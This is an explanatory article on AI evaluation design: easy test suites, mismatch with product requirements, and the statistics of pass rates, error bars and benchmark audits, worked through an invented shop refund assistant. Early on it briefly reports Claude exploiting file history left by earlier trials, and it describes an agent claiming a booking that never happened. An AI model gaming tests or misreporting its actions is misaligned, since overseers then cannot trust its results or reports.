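# Two common faults in AI evaluation suites: tests that are too easy, and tests of general capability in place of the product's requirements

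## What an evaluation suite is for, and the two faults

An eval, short for evaluation, tests an AI system by giving it an input and judging the result by a stated rule. Companies that build products on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, collect evals into an evaluation suite and run it before they release a new version. The new version may contain a different model or differ from the old one by a single reworded instruction. According to OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices*, traditional software tests are not enough for this work, because a model sometimes gives different outputs for the same input.

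Two faults in an evaluation suite can leave a team with a good score and a bad product. In an easy suite, nearly every version passes nearly every test, so the score cannot separate a better version from a worse one. In a suite with a requirement mismatch, the tests measure something other than the product's requirements, typically the model's general ability at mathematics, coding or conversation. A requirement is a checkable statement of what the product must or must not do.

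### How an eval works

Take an invented case. An online shop wants an assistant that chats with customers and pays refunds, and it writes down five requirements:

1. Verify the customer's identity before any refund.
2. Refund at most $100, and pass larger claims to a person.
3. State only what is on the shop's policy page.
4. Finish within ten turns of conversation.
5. Behave the same way when the same case recurs.

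The first four resemble a sample test in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers. Most of the vocabulary used here also comes from that guide. A task is a single test with fixed inputs and criteria for success. In one task for the shop, a customer might write that a $60 kettle arrived broken and ask for a refund. A second language model usually plays the customer. Each attempt at the task is a trial, and the complete record of a trial, including every message and tool use, is its transcript.

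A grader then judges the trial. Graders can be code, a model or a person, and one task can have several. Code can check that the refund was no more than $100 and that the identity check came before it. Checking that the policy page supports every statement in the reply requires reading, so a team would probably use a model for that and have a person check a sample of its verdicts. Anthropic also separates the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the trial ends. For example, an assistant can write that it has booked a flight when no reservation exists in the database. A careful grader for the shop therefore checks the payment records instead of relying on the assistant's reply.

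The harness is the software that sets up, runs and records each trial, applies the graders and adds up the results. The simplest result is the pass rate, the share of trials that succeeded. Each trial should start from a clean environment. Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the file history left by earlier trials.

One trial per task tells a team little about a system whose behaviour varies. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network that brings together nine countries and the European Union, recommends several trials per item for this reason. How to combine the trials is a separate decision, and it can change the score a great deal. Suppose the assistant attempts the kettle task ten times and succeeds eight times. The plain pass rate is 80%. A measure called pass@k gives the chance that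 at least one of k trials succeeds. With k set to three it comes to 100% here, since only two trials failed and any three must include a success. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, introduced the stricter pass^k, the chance that all k trials succeed. For a task with n trials and c successes, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. The benchmark averages this over tasks. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten kettle trials, and in 56 of them all three succeeded, so pass^3 is 47%.

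So the same ten transcripts can score 100%, 80% or 47%. Anthropic advises choosing the metric to fit the product, with pass@k for a tool that needs only one good answer among several and pass^k for an agent whose customers expect it to work every time. The shop's fifth requirement calls for pass^k.

### Testing a model and testing a product

The refund assistant consists of a model, the shop's written instructions, the tools that look up orders and issue refunds, the policy text that the software retrieves for the model, and the chat window. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) distinguish model-level evaluation, which looks mainly at a model's capabilities through benchmarks (published sets of tasks for comparing models), from product-level evaluation, which covers the model, the interface and the workflow in the context where people use them. OpenAI's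 *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) makes much the same distinction between "frontier evals" of models and "contextual evals" of one product or workflow, and likens evals to product requirements documents.

The distinction between model and product matters because some failures occur only in the product. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives a progression from a general-purpose model that invents a historical fact, to a customer-service chatbot that invents a refund policy, to a system with tools that pays the wrong refund or claims to have done something it has not done. A model without a refund tool cannot pay anyone, so no test of the model alone will catch a wrong payment.

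Each part a team adds to the product also adds something to test. OpenAI's guide gives a customer-service example. If the software only sorts messages into categories such as "order status" and "return policy", the team mainly has to check that it chooses the right category. Once it can use tools, the team also has to check that it picks the right tool and copies the order number correctly. If several agents share the work, the team has to test the handoffs as well, because agents can pass a customer around in a circle.

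General capability tests cover very little of this, and weren't designed to. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a set of answers to questions from engineers and product managers, discusses an agent that cancels orders. Its makers need to know whether it selects the correct order and waits for the cancellation to go through before confirming it to the customer. A high score on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) or Terminal-Bench (complex command-line tasks) gives them little information on either point, because those benchmarks have no access to the company's systems.

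NIST, the US standards agency, takes a similar view of what benchmarks can do. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes them as a common tool that may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but says they cannot meet every objective. For the others, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) offers a draft four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives, on the grounds that requirements vary significantly from one use to another.

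### What the team wants to know

NAAIMES tells evaluators to first decide why they are running an evaluation, because the purpose shapes the choice of tests, the scoring and the reporting. A product team usually wants to know one of four things: whether a change has broken something, whether the new version is better than the old one, which model to use, or whether the product is fit for release. A score that is ideal for one purpose can be useless for another.

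A team keeps a regression set of tasks the product already handles to check whether a change has broken something. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of core workflows and past failures that runs automatically whenever the model, the instruction templates or the retrieval method changes, or the underlying documents undergo a major update. The team compares the new results with the old ones, ignoring differences in wording and looking for new factual errors, weaker refusals or leaks of private data. Anthropic's guide says the pass rate for such a set should be nearly 100%, so that any drop signals a break. If the rate were usually around 80%, the team could easily miss a new failure among the usual ones.

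A hard set, made up of tasks that the system still often fails, is used to test whether a new version is better. Anthropic calls these capability evals and says they should start at a low pass rate. If the old version already passes everything, the new one can't score higher. NAAIMES calls a benchmark saturated when it no longer usefully separates the high-scoring models. Tasks that every version fails can't separate versions either. In Anthropic's experience, when a leading model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is most likely broken.

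Anthropic reports that Qodo, a start-up that makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests consisted of coding problems to solve in one go and missed the model's gains on longer, more complex work. Qodo then built a new set of tests with longer tasks, which showed those gains much more clearly. Anthropic sells the model and has an interest in the story, but the explanation is plausible enough.

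Choosing a model also requires tasks on which the candidates perform differently. Published benchmarks can narrow the field, and hamel.dev recommends them for finding a promising starting point. The shop would then have to test each candidate inside the assistant on the shop's own cases.

Judging fitness for release is different because the team compares the product with a standard, not with another version. Van der Maden and colleagues split this work into separate decisions that people often treat as one. The construct is the quality that matters, such as faithfulness to the shop's policy. The measurement is a way of observing it, such as a grader that compares each reply with the policy page. The metric turns the observations into a number, such as the share of replies without an unsupported statement. The criterion is the number the product has to reach. In an example from Yan's *Product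 Evals in Three Simple Steps* (2025), the criterion is a defect rate below 5%. Yan also separates measures that can block a release from those the team hopes to keep improving. Singapore AISI recommends having no pass mark for failures that are unacceptable however well the system does overall. If one turns up in testing, the team should fix it and test again. Paying a refund to a stranger is surely one of these failures. Where an absolute standard is hard to set, the institute suggests comparing the product with an earlier version, a similar system or a human doing the same job.

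The shop should want a full score on tests of that kind, provided they include cases that could trip the assistant up. hamel.dev warns that a team passing 100% of its evals is probably not challenging its system enough, and suggests that a 70% pass rate might be more meaningful. Whether a high score is a fault depends on what the team is trying to find out, so this popular advice is sound for a hard set but wrong for a regression set. The same page makes an exception for an expensive grader that checks whether a legal assistant discloses confidential information. Even with every test passing, hamel.dev would still run it before each release, because a leak would do so much harm, while trying to make the tests harder. For an equally expensive grader of general answer quality, also with every test passing but with less at stake, the page suggests running it every two weeks or so, or retiring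 it.

As the product improves, tasks also "graduate", in Anthropic's term, from the hard set to the regression set. A suite can become too easy even if it was designed well. A team can write demanding tests, adopt two or three better models over the following year, and find that the product now passes those tests every time. If the team still uses them to decide which version is better, its suite is too easy.

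### Why the two faults are independent

A suite can have either fault without the other, because whether it is too easy depends on the versions being compared, while whether it has a requirement mismatch depends on the product. The same 200 tasks may clearly separate two weak models but fail to separate two strong ones. A suite that fits a travel agent's assistant may be irrelevant to a bank's. A mismatched suite lacks construct validity, which NAAIMES defines as whether an evaluation measures the concept it purports to measure.

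A suite can be hard and still be irrelevant to the product. If the shop tested its assistant on research-level mathematics, the candidate models might get very different scores, but the shop still wouldn't know whether any of them checks a customer's identity.

Tests that are relevant to a product can still be easy or hard. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, reported that leading models routinely pass more than 80% of the simulated customer-service tasks in the airline, retail and telecom parts of the τ-bench family on the first attempt. On a newer part, which also simulates customer service but requires the agent to find its answers in a body of company documents, the best model at the time, GPT-5.5, scored 37.4%.

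*τ^τ-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can build working agents, contains a case similar to the shop's. An AI developer built a service agent for a retailer and wrote ten test scenarios for it. The scenarios were relevant to the agent's work, covering identity checks by email, cancellations, exchanges and changes of payment method. The agent passed all ten but scored 59.7% on a separate suite that the developer had not seen, failing on branches of the retailer's policy that the ten scenarios had not covered. The case also shows that a suite can match a product's requirements only in part, testing some well and leaving others out.

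Fixing one fault therefore does not fix the other. If a suite tests general capability instead of the product's requirements, harder general questions would widen its range of scores without making it more relevant. Tests written from the requirements can still be too easy, for instance if every simulated customer claims $20 and offers proof of identity without being asked.

### The shop's first suite

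The shop's first suite has both faults. It consists of 200 general customer-service questions, such as how to answer an angry customer or how to word an apology for a late parcel. 180 of them are so easy that every version the shop is considering passes them. A version that failed all the other 20 would still score 90%.

None of the 200 questions involves using the refund tool, so the suite cannot show whether the assistant would pay someone whose identity it has not checked, or pay out $400 when it should have called a person. A version that refunds any amount to anyone who asks could score 200 out of 200. The questions do not test the policy requirement either, because a tactful apology is a good answer whatever the shop's policy page contains. A single question and answer cannot show whether a refund conversation would end within ten turns. To check whether the assistant treats the same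 refund case the same way twice, the shop would have to run a refund case at least twice, and the suite contains none. The shop needs different tasks, because raising the pass mark from 90% to 99% would not test any of these requirements.

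## What a nearly perfect score can and cannot show

Suppose the shop drops its general questions and writes 200 refund tasks from its five requirements. The new suite fits the product but is still mostly easy. In 180 tasks, an honest customer makes a small claim and proves their identity straight away, and both the old and new versions of the assistant pass 99% of the time. In the other 20, which test the cases that worry the shop most, the customer argues, changes the story or poses as somebody else. The old version passes these 40% of the time and the new one 60%, but their expected scores over the whole suite are 93.1% and 95.1%. How far scores move by chance determines whether the shop can recognise this two-point gain as real.

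### How far a score moves by chance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a suite as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of tasks that the team could have used. A different draw would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical size of that movement. For tasks with a pass or fail result it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the pass rate, written as a fraction, and n is the number of tasks. With 200 tasks, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points for the old version and 1.5 for the new one. If the shop treats the two scores as separate measurements, the standard error of the difference between them is

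SE(difference) = √(SE(old)² + SE(new)²),

or 2.35 points. By convention, a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured value. The shop could therefore say only that the true change lies somewhere between a loss of 2.6 points and a gain of 6.6. If it ran both versions on the suite again and again, the old version would come out ahead about one time in ten. (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, build their index of benchmark saturation on the same standard error.)

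Now suppose all 200 tasks are hard, and the old version scores 40% and the new one 60%. The standard error of the difference is 4.9 points, twice what it was before, but the gap is ten times as large. The interval runs from about 10 to 30 points, so the new version is clearly better.

### Comparing versions task by task

The shop can do better than subtract one total from the other, because both versions attempt the same tasks. Let G be the number of tasks that only the new version passes (gains) and L the number that only the old version passes (losses). The difference in score is (G − L)/n, and its standard error is

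SE(paired) = √(G + L − (G − L)²/n) / n.

In the mixed suite, the shop should expect about nine gains and five losses. Pairing the results by task then reduces the standard error from 2.35 points to 1.86. Miller calls this reduction "free" because it needs no extra trials. Pairing helps to the extent that the same tasks are easy or hard for both versions, because it removes this shared variation from the comparison. A suite of 200 equally hard tasks has no such variation to remove, so the standard error stays at 4.9 points.

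A gain of 2 points with a standard error of 1.86 is far from convincing. The evidence is weak even in the most favorable case, where the new version passes everything the old one passes plus four more tasks. If the versions were equally good, each of the four changed results would be equally likely to favor either version, and all four would favor the same version one time in eight.

A task that both versions pass is neither a gain nor a loss, so it adds nothing to the comparison. Adding 1,000 of them would shrink the gap and the standard error by the same factor and leave the ratio between them where it was. In practice easy tasks do slight harm. Each version slips at random on 1% of them, and these slips account for about a quarter of the expected gains and losses. The shop would see the improvement a little more clearly if it threw the 180 easy tasks away:

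| Suite | Gap (points) | Standard error, unpaired | Standard error, paired | Gap ÷ paired standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 easy and 20 hard tasks | 2 | 2.35 | 1.86 | 1.1 |
| 20 hard tasks alone | 20 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 1.3 |
| 200 hard tasks | 20 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.1 |

Twenty hard tasks are too few, but the shop can also run each of them several times. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds of noise. Prediction noise arises because a model's answers to the same question vary, and data noise arises because the suite contains only a sample of the possible questions. Averaging over repeated trials reduces only the prediction noise. Wang measured both kinds across more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that prediction noise is usually the larger in paired comparisons, so averaging helps. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical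 models must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Either pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

For the shop, running the 20 hard tasks ten times would take about as many trials as running the whole suite once, and would cut the standard error of the 20-point gap from 15.5 to 4.9. The smaller error applies only to those 20 tasks. Real hard cases surely differ from one another, and the shop still has only 20 examples of them, however many times it repeats the tasks.

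Miller also gives a formula for the number of tasks a team needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ².

Here δ is the smallest difference the team wants to detect, and V is the variance of the task-by-task difference between the versions. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size δ. With plausible values, Miller finds that detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 969 questions. For the shop, the formula gives about 1,360 tasks if nine in ten are easy, but only 94 if all are hard. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing eval results, includes a function for this calculation.

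Anthropic advises that 20 to 50 simple tasks are a great start for a new product, because early changes to a system tend to have large effects. That advice is consistent with these numbers. By Miller's formula, 50 tasks of medium difficulty can reliably detect a gap of about 27 points, which is enough for a team fixing major faults but far too coarse for choosing between two good models.

All of this assumes that the tasks are independent. If the shop wrote 20 customer stories and reworded each one ten times, its 200 tasks would provide fewer than 200 independent pieces of evidence. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing that found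 that typical evaluation pipelines also report standard errors that are too small, by 40 to 60%.

### How much each task contributes

It may seem odd that the hard tasks, whose results are the noisiest, are also the most useful. Item response theory, a branch of statistics that grew up around school and university exams, explains why. In its common two-parameter form, the chance that a version passes a task is

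p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the ability of the version, b is the difficulty of the task and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. A version whose ability equals the difficulty of the task passes half the time.

The value of a task depends on how much the chance of passing changes when ability changes a little, compared with the noise in the result. The slope of the curve is a × p(1 − p), and the variance of a single pass or fail result is p(1 − p). Squaring the slope and dividing by the variance gives the Fisher information of the task:

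I = a² × p(1 − p).

The more information a set of tasks provides in total, the more precise the estimate of ability. Results near p = 0.5 are noisy, but the curve is steep enough there to more than compensate. Near p = 0.99 the curve is almost flat, so a better version and a worse one get nearly the same results. For equal discrimination, a task at p = 0.5 provides about 25 times as much information as one at p = 0.99 (0.25/0.0099). In the shop's suite, the 180 easy tasks provide a total of 1.8 units and the 20 hard ones provide 4.8, so a tenth of the tasks provide nearly three quarters of the information.

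Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) built a testing method on this formula in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They first used the results of 102 models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every question in six published benchmarks. When a new model answers a question, the software estimates its ability and picks the remaining question that gives the most information at that level. This repeats until the model has answered a set number of questions. A model that answers correctly usually gets a harder question next. Computerised exams for people have long worked this way.

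The researchers tested the method on six models, using snapshots saved during training. To check validity, they measured how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same ability. The prediction was off by an average of 15.2 places with 50 randomly chosen questions and ordinary accuracy, compared with 8.8 places with adaptive selection. Adaptive selection also reduced a measure of how much the score varied between successive snapshots from 19.1 to 6.5. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the method beat random selection on both measures with a fiftieth of the questions.

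To find out where the gains came from, Hofmann and colleagues also scored randomly chosen questions with item response theory. This alone cut the error in rank from 15.2 to 11.1 places but reduced instability only from 19.1 to 15.7. Most of the extra stability therefore came from choosing the right questions. The advantage shrank as the number of questions grew, and with 500 questions the error in rank was 8.3 places against 9.1.

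During the last 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, wavered around the same level, while the adaptive estimate of its ability kept rising. The benchmark could still measure progress, but the plain average obscured it by including many questions the model had long since mastered. Adaptive selection also reduced the number of faulty questions. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set. Strong models do no better than weak ones on a question with a wrong answer key, so its discrimination is low and the software seldom selects it.

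Wang is sceptical of item response theory for language models and cites earlier work in which it did not perform well. Wang argues that a few questions cannot give a reliable signal when a model's answers vary a lot between attempts. Hofmann and colleagues agree that earlier methods of this kind made scores less stable, but attribute this to giving every model the same fixed questions. Their results support this explanation, though only for models in training and for benchmarks with plenty of past results. Their method also needs regular updating, because it cannot rank the difficulty of questions that none of the original models could answer.

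A shop with results from three versions of one assistant, rather than from 102 models, cannot estimate difficulty and discrimination this way. It can still run each task several times on recent versions, record the pass rates, and build its hard set from tasks with middling rates. It should not build its whole suite that way. An adaptive test would almost never include an honest customer with a broken $60 kettle, because every version handles that customer well, yet such customers are most of the shop's business.

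### What a clean sheet guarantees

Easy tests are useful for estimating how often the shop's assistant fails, but not for finding out which version is better. Suppose the assistant passes 200 refund tasks out of 200. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the assistant never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this is part of a wider problem with small suites. In simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true pass rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older method that still gives sensible results when the pass rate is near 0% or 100%. For 200 passes out of 200, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 98.1% to 100%.

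A simpler calculation gives a ceiling on the failure rate. If the assistant fails a fraction q of cases, the chance that it passes n independent tasks in a row is (1 − q)^n. The largest q that the shop cannot rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − q)^n = 0.05 gives, very nearly,

q = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 200 clean passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5%. To get the ceiling below 0.1%, the shop needs about 3,000 clean passes. A single failure in the 200 would raise the ceiling from 1.5% to 2.35%. In a similar calculation for a 5% limit at 90% confidence, *CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with certifying automated control systems, finds that a team needs 45 tests if none fails, 77 if one fails and 105 if two do.

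Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to tests in which people try to provoke harmful output from a model. A model that produced such output once in 1,000 attempts would still have a 73% chance of producing none on StrongREJECT, a well-known set of 313 prompts. An assistant that mishandled one refund in 1,000 would have an 82% chance of passing all 200 of the shop's tasks.

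The ceiling applies only to cases like the ones in the test. It covers customers' tasks only if the shop draws its test tasks at random from real use, or from something very close to it. If engineers made the tasks up, 200 clean passes put a ceiling only on the failure rate among cases those engineers would think of. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation* (2026), a paper on software that turns written descriptions into engineering models, sets a good example. It reports 604 successes in 604 cases and puts the failure rate below about 0.5%, but limits that claim to the mixture of cases it tested. Repetition also raises the ceiling. If the shop's 200 tasks were ten stories in 20 wordings each, and the wording made no difference, the shop would really have ten tests and a ceiling of 26%.

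The grader's thoroughness matters just as much. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, says that anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects" should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. A grader that never checks the payment records could report no errors for an assistant that pays the wrong people.

Dangerous cases may be rare in a sample of real use. Suppose an impostor turns up in one refund conversation in 500. A random sample of 200 conversations would contain no impostor about two times in three, and the shop would then learn almost nothing about its identity check from a perfect score. The shop should collect a separate set of impostor cases. If the assistant passes all 200 cases in such a set, the shop can be 95% confident that at most about 1.5% of impostors get through, or three refund conversations in 100,000. This assumes that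 the test impostors are as cunning as real ones, which is hard to verify.

Sampling becomes impractical when the failure rate must be very low. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a program fails at most once in a billion runs would take three billion runs without a failure. If a mathematical proof covers all but a thousandth of the cases, three million such runs are enough. The shop can do something similar with its $100 limit by programming the refund tool to reject any larger amount. It would then have to test that code, but would no longer need thousands of conversations to learn whether the model stays within the limit.

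In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) show that an easy test can distinguish between models if it is large enough. They took school arithmetic problems that models almost always solve and varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. To reduce random slips, they had each model answer several times and took the majority answer. On one problem, two models both scored above 99.9%, but one failed 2.4 times as often as the other (0.061% against 0.025%). No ordinary benchmark would detect that difference.

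The failures were also concentrated in particular cases. On a problem about coloured golf balls, 82% of one model's errors occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Kim and colleagues used this pattern to reduce the number of test runs. Their software tests a sample, records which names and numbers led to errors, and then tests those more often. It gives the over-tested cases less weight in the final estimate, so the result still describes the whole range of problems. In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling for the same precision. The reduction was usually much smaller, and there was almost none where errors were widely scattered. The experiments covered only small models and arithmetic, but a refund assistant's errors could easily be concentrated in the same way, for example in orders with two items at the same price.

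### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A ceiling on the failure rate applies to a single conversation. Other requirements concern several attempts at the same thing, and for those a team needs pass@k or pass^k. If each trial succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. Its chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%, while its chance of succeeding at least once in three tries is 98%. Repetition also magnifies small differences between high scores. An assistant that handles a case correctly 99% of the time has a 37% chance of getting it right 100 times in a row, while one that handles it correctly 99.9% of the time has a 90% chance.

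Pass^k is slightly stricter than the shop's fifth requirement, which is only that the assistant treat the same case the same way each time. An assistant that wrongly refuses the same valid claim every time meets that requirement but scores zero on pass^k. Few shops would object to the stricter measure. Neither measure suits the identity check, because the shop wants to know what fraction of impostors get through. The 3/n ceiling is suited to that.

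A suite's average pass rate does not determine its pass^k. An average of 75% could mean that the assistant passes every task three times in four, which makes pass^3 42%. It could also mean that it always passes three quarters of the tasks and always fails the rest, which makes pass^3 75%. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of trials, and it passed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If it had had the same 66.5% chance of passing each task, it would have passed almost none of them all 20 times, so it must have been dependable on nearly half of the tasks and much weaker on the others. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, passed 57.4% of trials, only 9 points fewer, but it passed just 17.6% of the tasks all 20 times. A shop that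 compared only the averages would badly underestimate the difference between the two models.

Repeating one task also differs from testing many tasks of the same kind. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on ten variants of each type of office task, with different records and values in each. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 78.7% of the time but succeeded on all ten variants for only 40.6% of the task types. The shop needs to repeat one kettle claim to see whether the assistant is consistent, and to test kettle claims from many customers to see whether it can deal with broken kettles.

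A reliable estimate of pass^k needs many more than k trials. *AgentWorld* (2026), a system for simulating users, gives the example of an agent with eight successes in ten trials. The standard estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%, which *AgentWorld* presents as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or 17%. The standard estimate is correct on average over many repetitions of the experiment, but it varies widely when each has only ten trials. Nine successes would have given 20%, and ten would have given 100%.

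## Audits of published benchmarks

The shop can tell from its own results whether its suite is too easy, but finding out how common the two faults are would require examining many suites. Companies rarely publish theirs, so researchers have audited public benchmarks instead. One large audit covers saturation and another covers construct validity.

### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues began with 61 reports that developers such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba published about their models between January 2022 and November 2025. The reports used 190 benchmarks in total. The researchers kept those that were text-only, had clear scoring rules and a current leaderboard, and appeared in at least five reports. They then added others from widely cited papers and from searches for under-represented kinds, such as multilingual ones. The final 60 range from school arithmetic to research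 mathematics. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and origin, and the scores of its top five models.

Under one definition, a benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score models can reach. If the scores are indistinguishable but far below that maximum, the benchmark has stagnated. It could become informative again if a better kind of model scored higher.

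To put a number on this, the researchers take the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard and divide it by its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE and S = e^(−R²).

The saturation index S is 1 when the two models tie, and it approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. The researchers describe saturation as high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9. Their standard error is the ordinary unpaired one, except that they replace the number of items, n, with its square root. Take a benchmark of 10,000 items on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth 93%. The square root of 10,000 is 100, so

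SE = √(0.95 × 0.05 / 100 + 0.93 × 0.07 / 100) = 0.0336.

R is then 0.02/0.0336, or 0.60, and S is about 0.70, just enough to count as high.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old. In a statistical model that included all the properties, age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation, which was higher in older benchmarks and lower in larger ones. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Multiple-choice benchmarks were no more saturated than open-ended ones, and hiding the test questions from the public had no detectable effect.

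The count of 29 depends heavily on the square root. With the full 10,000 items, the standard error in the example falls from 3.4 points to 0.34. The two-point gap is then six standard errors wide, and S is practically zero. The same change has large effects on the five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues work through as examples. The last column here applies their formula with the full n:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth (points) | S with √n | S with n |
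|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

The researchers chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have dominated the results. That is reasonable for ranking benchmarks of very different sizes, but it makes S a poor guide to whether two models really differ. Related questions can justify a larger standard error. In Miller's DROP example it is about three times as large, but the square root makes it ten times as large for a benchmark of 10,000 items.

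Akhtar and colleagues checked this by recalculating S with the full n. They sort S into five bands, from very low to very high, and only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The study is therefore decent evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but weak evidence that nearly half are saturated.

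The band names can also mislead in the other direction. With the full n, MATH-500 has low saturation, yet the gap between its first- and fifth-ranked models is only 1.4 standard errors, less than the conventional threshold of 1.96. A gap reaches that threshold only when S falls to about 0.02.

The index doesn't account for how close scores are to the maximum, so it cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation. LiveBench, for example, has one of the highest values although the best models score only about 79% on it. The formula for S also includes the number of items, so larger benchmarks would tend to look less saturated even if size had no other benefit.

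The finding that private test sets gave no protection against saturation is the weakest, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If private benchmarks saturated at the same rate as the rest, all four would avoid saturation by chance about one time in fourteen. The study therefore had almost no chance of detecting any protection, since even a result in which none of the four saturated would have fallen short of the usual standard of evidence.

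### Construct validity in 445 benchmarks

The second audit, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), examined whether benchmarks measure what their makers say they measure. It started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. Twenty-nine experts reviewed those and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, an expert answered 21 questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, what tasks it used, how it scored them and what its makers claimed.

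The questions drew on several kinds of validity, which began as ideas in psychological testing and also apply to the shop's refund suite. A suite has face validity if it looks like a test of refund handling, and content validity if its tasks cover every important part of the job, including the identity check. It has ecological validity if the simulated conversations resemble real ones, and predictive validity if the score predicts the assistant's later performance. Convergent validity means the score agrees with other tests of the same thing. Discriminant validity means the score doesn't simply follow something else, such as how polite the assistant sounds.

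Bean and colleagues found weaknesses in nearly every paper. About a fifth did not define what they were measuring. Among those that did, 47.8% used a contested definition, because the term, such as "harmlessness", has several rival meanings or no clear one. In 12.3% of the papers, all the tasks came from convenience sampling, which means using whatever data is easily available, and another 27.0% relied on it in part. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, while 28.5% used only artificial ones. Just 16.0% reported any uncertainty estimate or statistical test when comparing models.

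Convenience sampling can distort a score in ways that are easy to overlook. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that students take without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how it would handle larger numbers, which are harder for language models. The shop would make the same mistake if it took all its tasks from the help desk's training manual, where customers tend to explain their problem clearly and have the order number ready.

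About half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid. The experts defined evidence broadly, counting a statement by one group of benchmark makers that its tasks came from actual coding problems, and an argument by another that its design captured what users wanted. Comparing the benchmark with a more realistic setting would be a better test of validity, but only 31.2% of the papers did so.

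These figures describe how researchers build and report benchmarks, not how far the resulting scores mislead anyone. A benchmark of pure arithmetic has little need for real-world tasks, and a test can separate good models from bad ones even if the concept it is named after is disputed. The percentages are also approximate. When two experts independently reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was only a little more than halfway between chance and perfect. The review also excluded benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Still, the 16.0% figure for statistical testing would have to be very wrong for the true rate to be adequate.

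A product team that starts from written requirements avoids much of the trouble that the makers of these benchmarks have with contested definitions, because "refund at most $100" isn't hard to define the way "reasoning" is. If the shop chose a vaguer requirement, such as that its assistant must be "helpful", it would have the same problem as the researchers.

### An easy benchmark that misses the job

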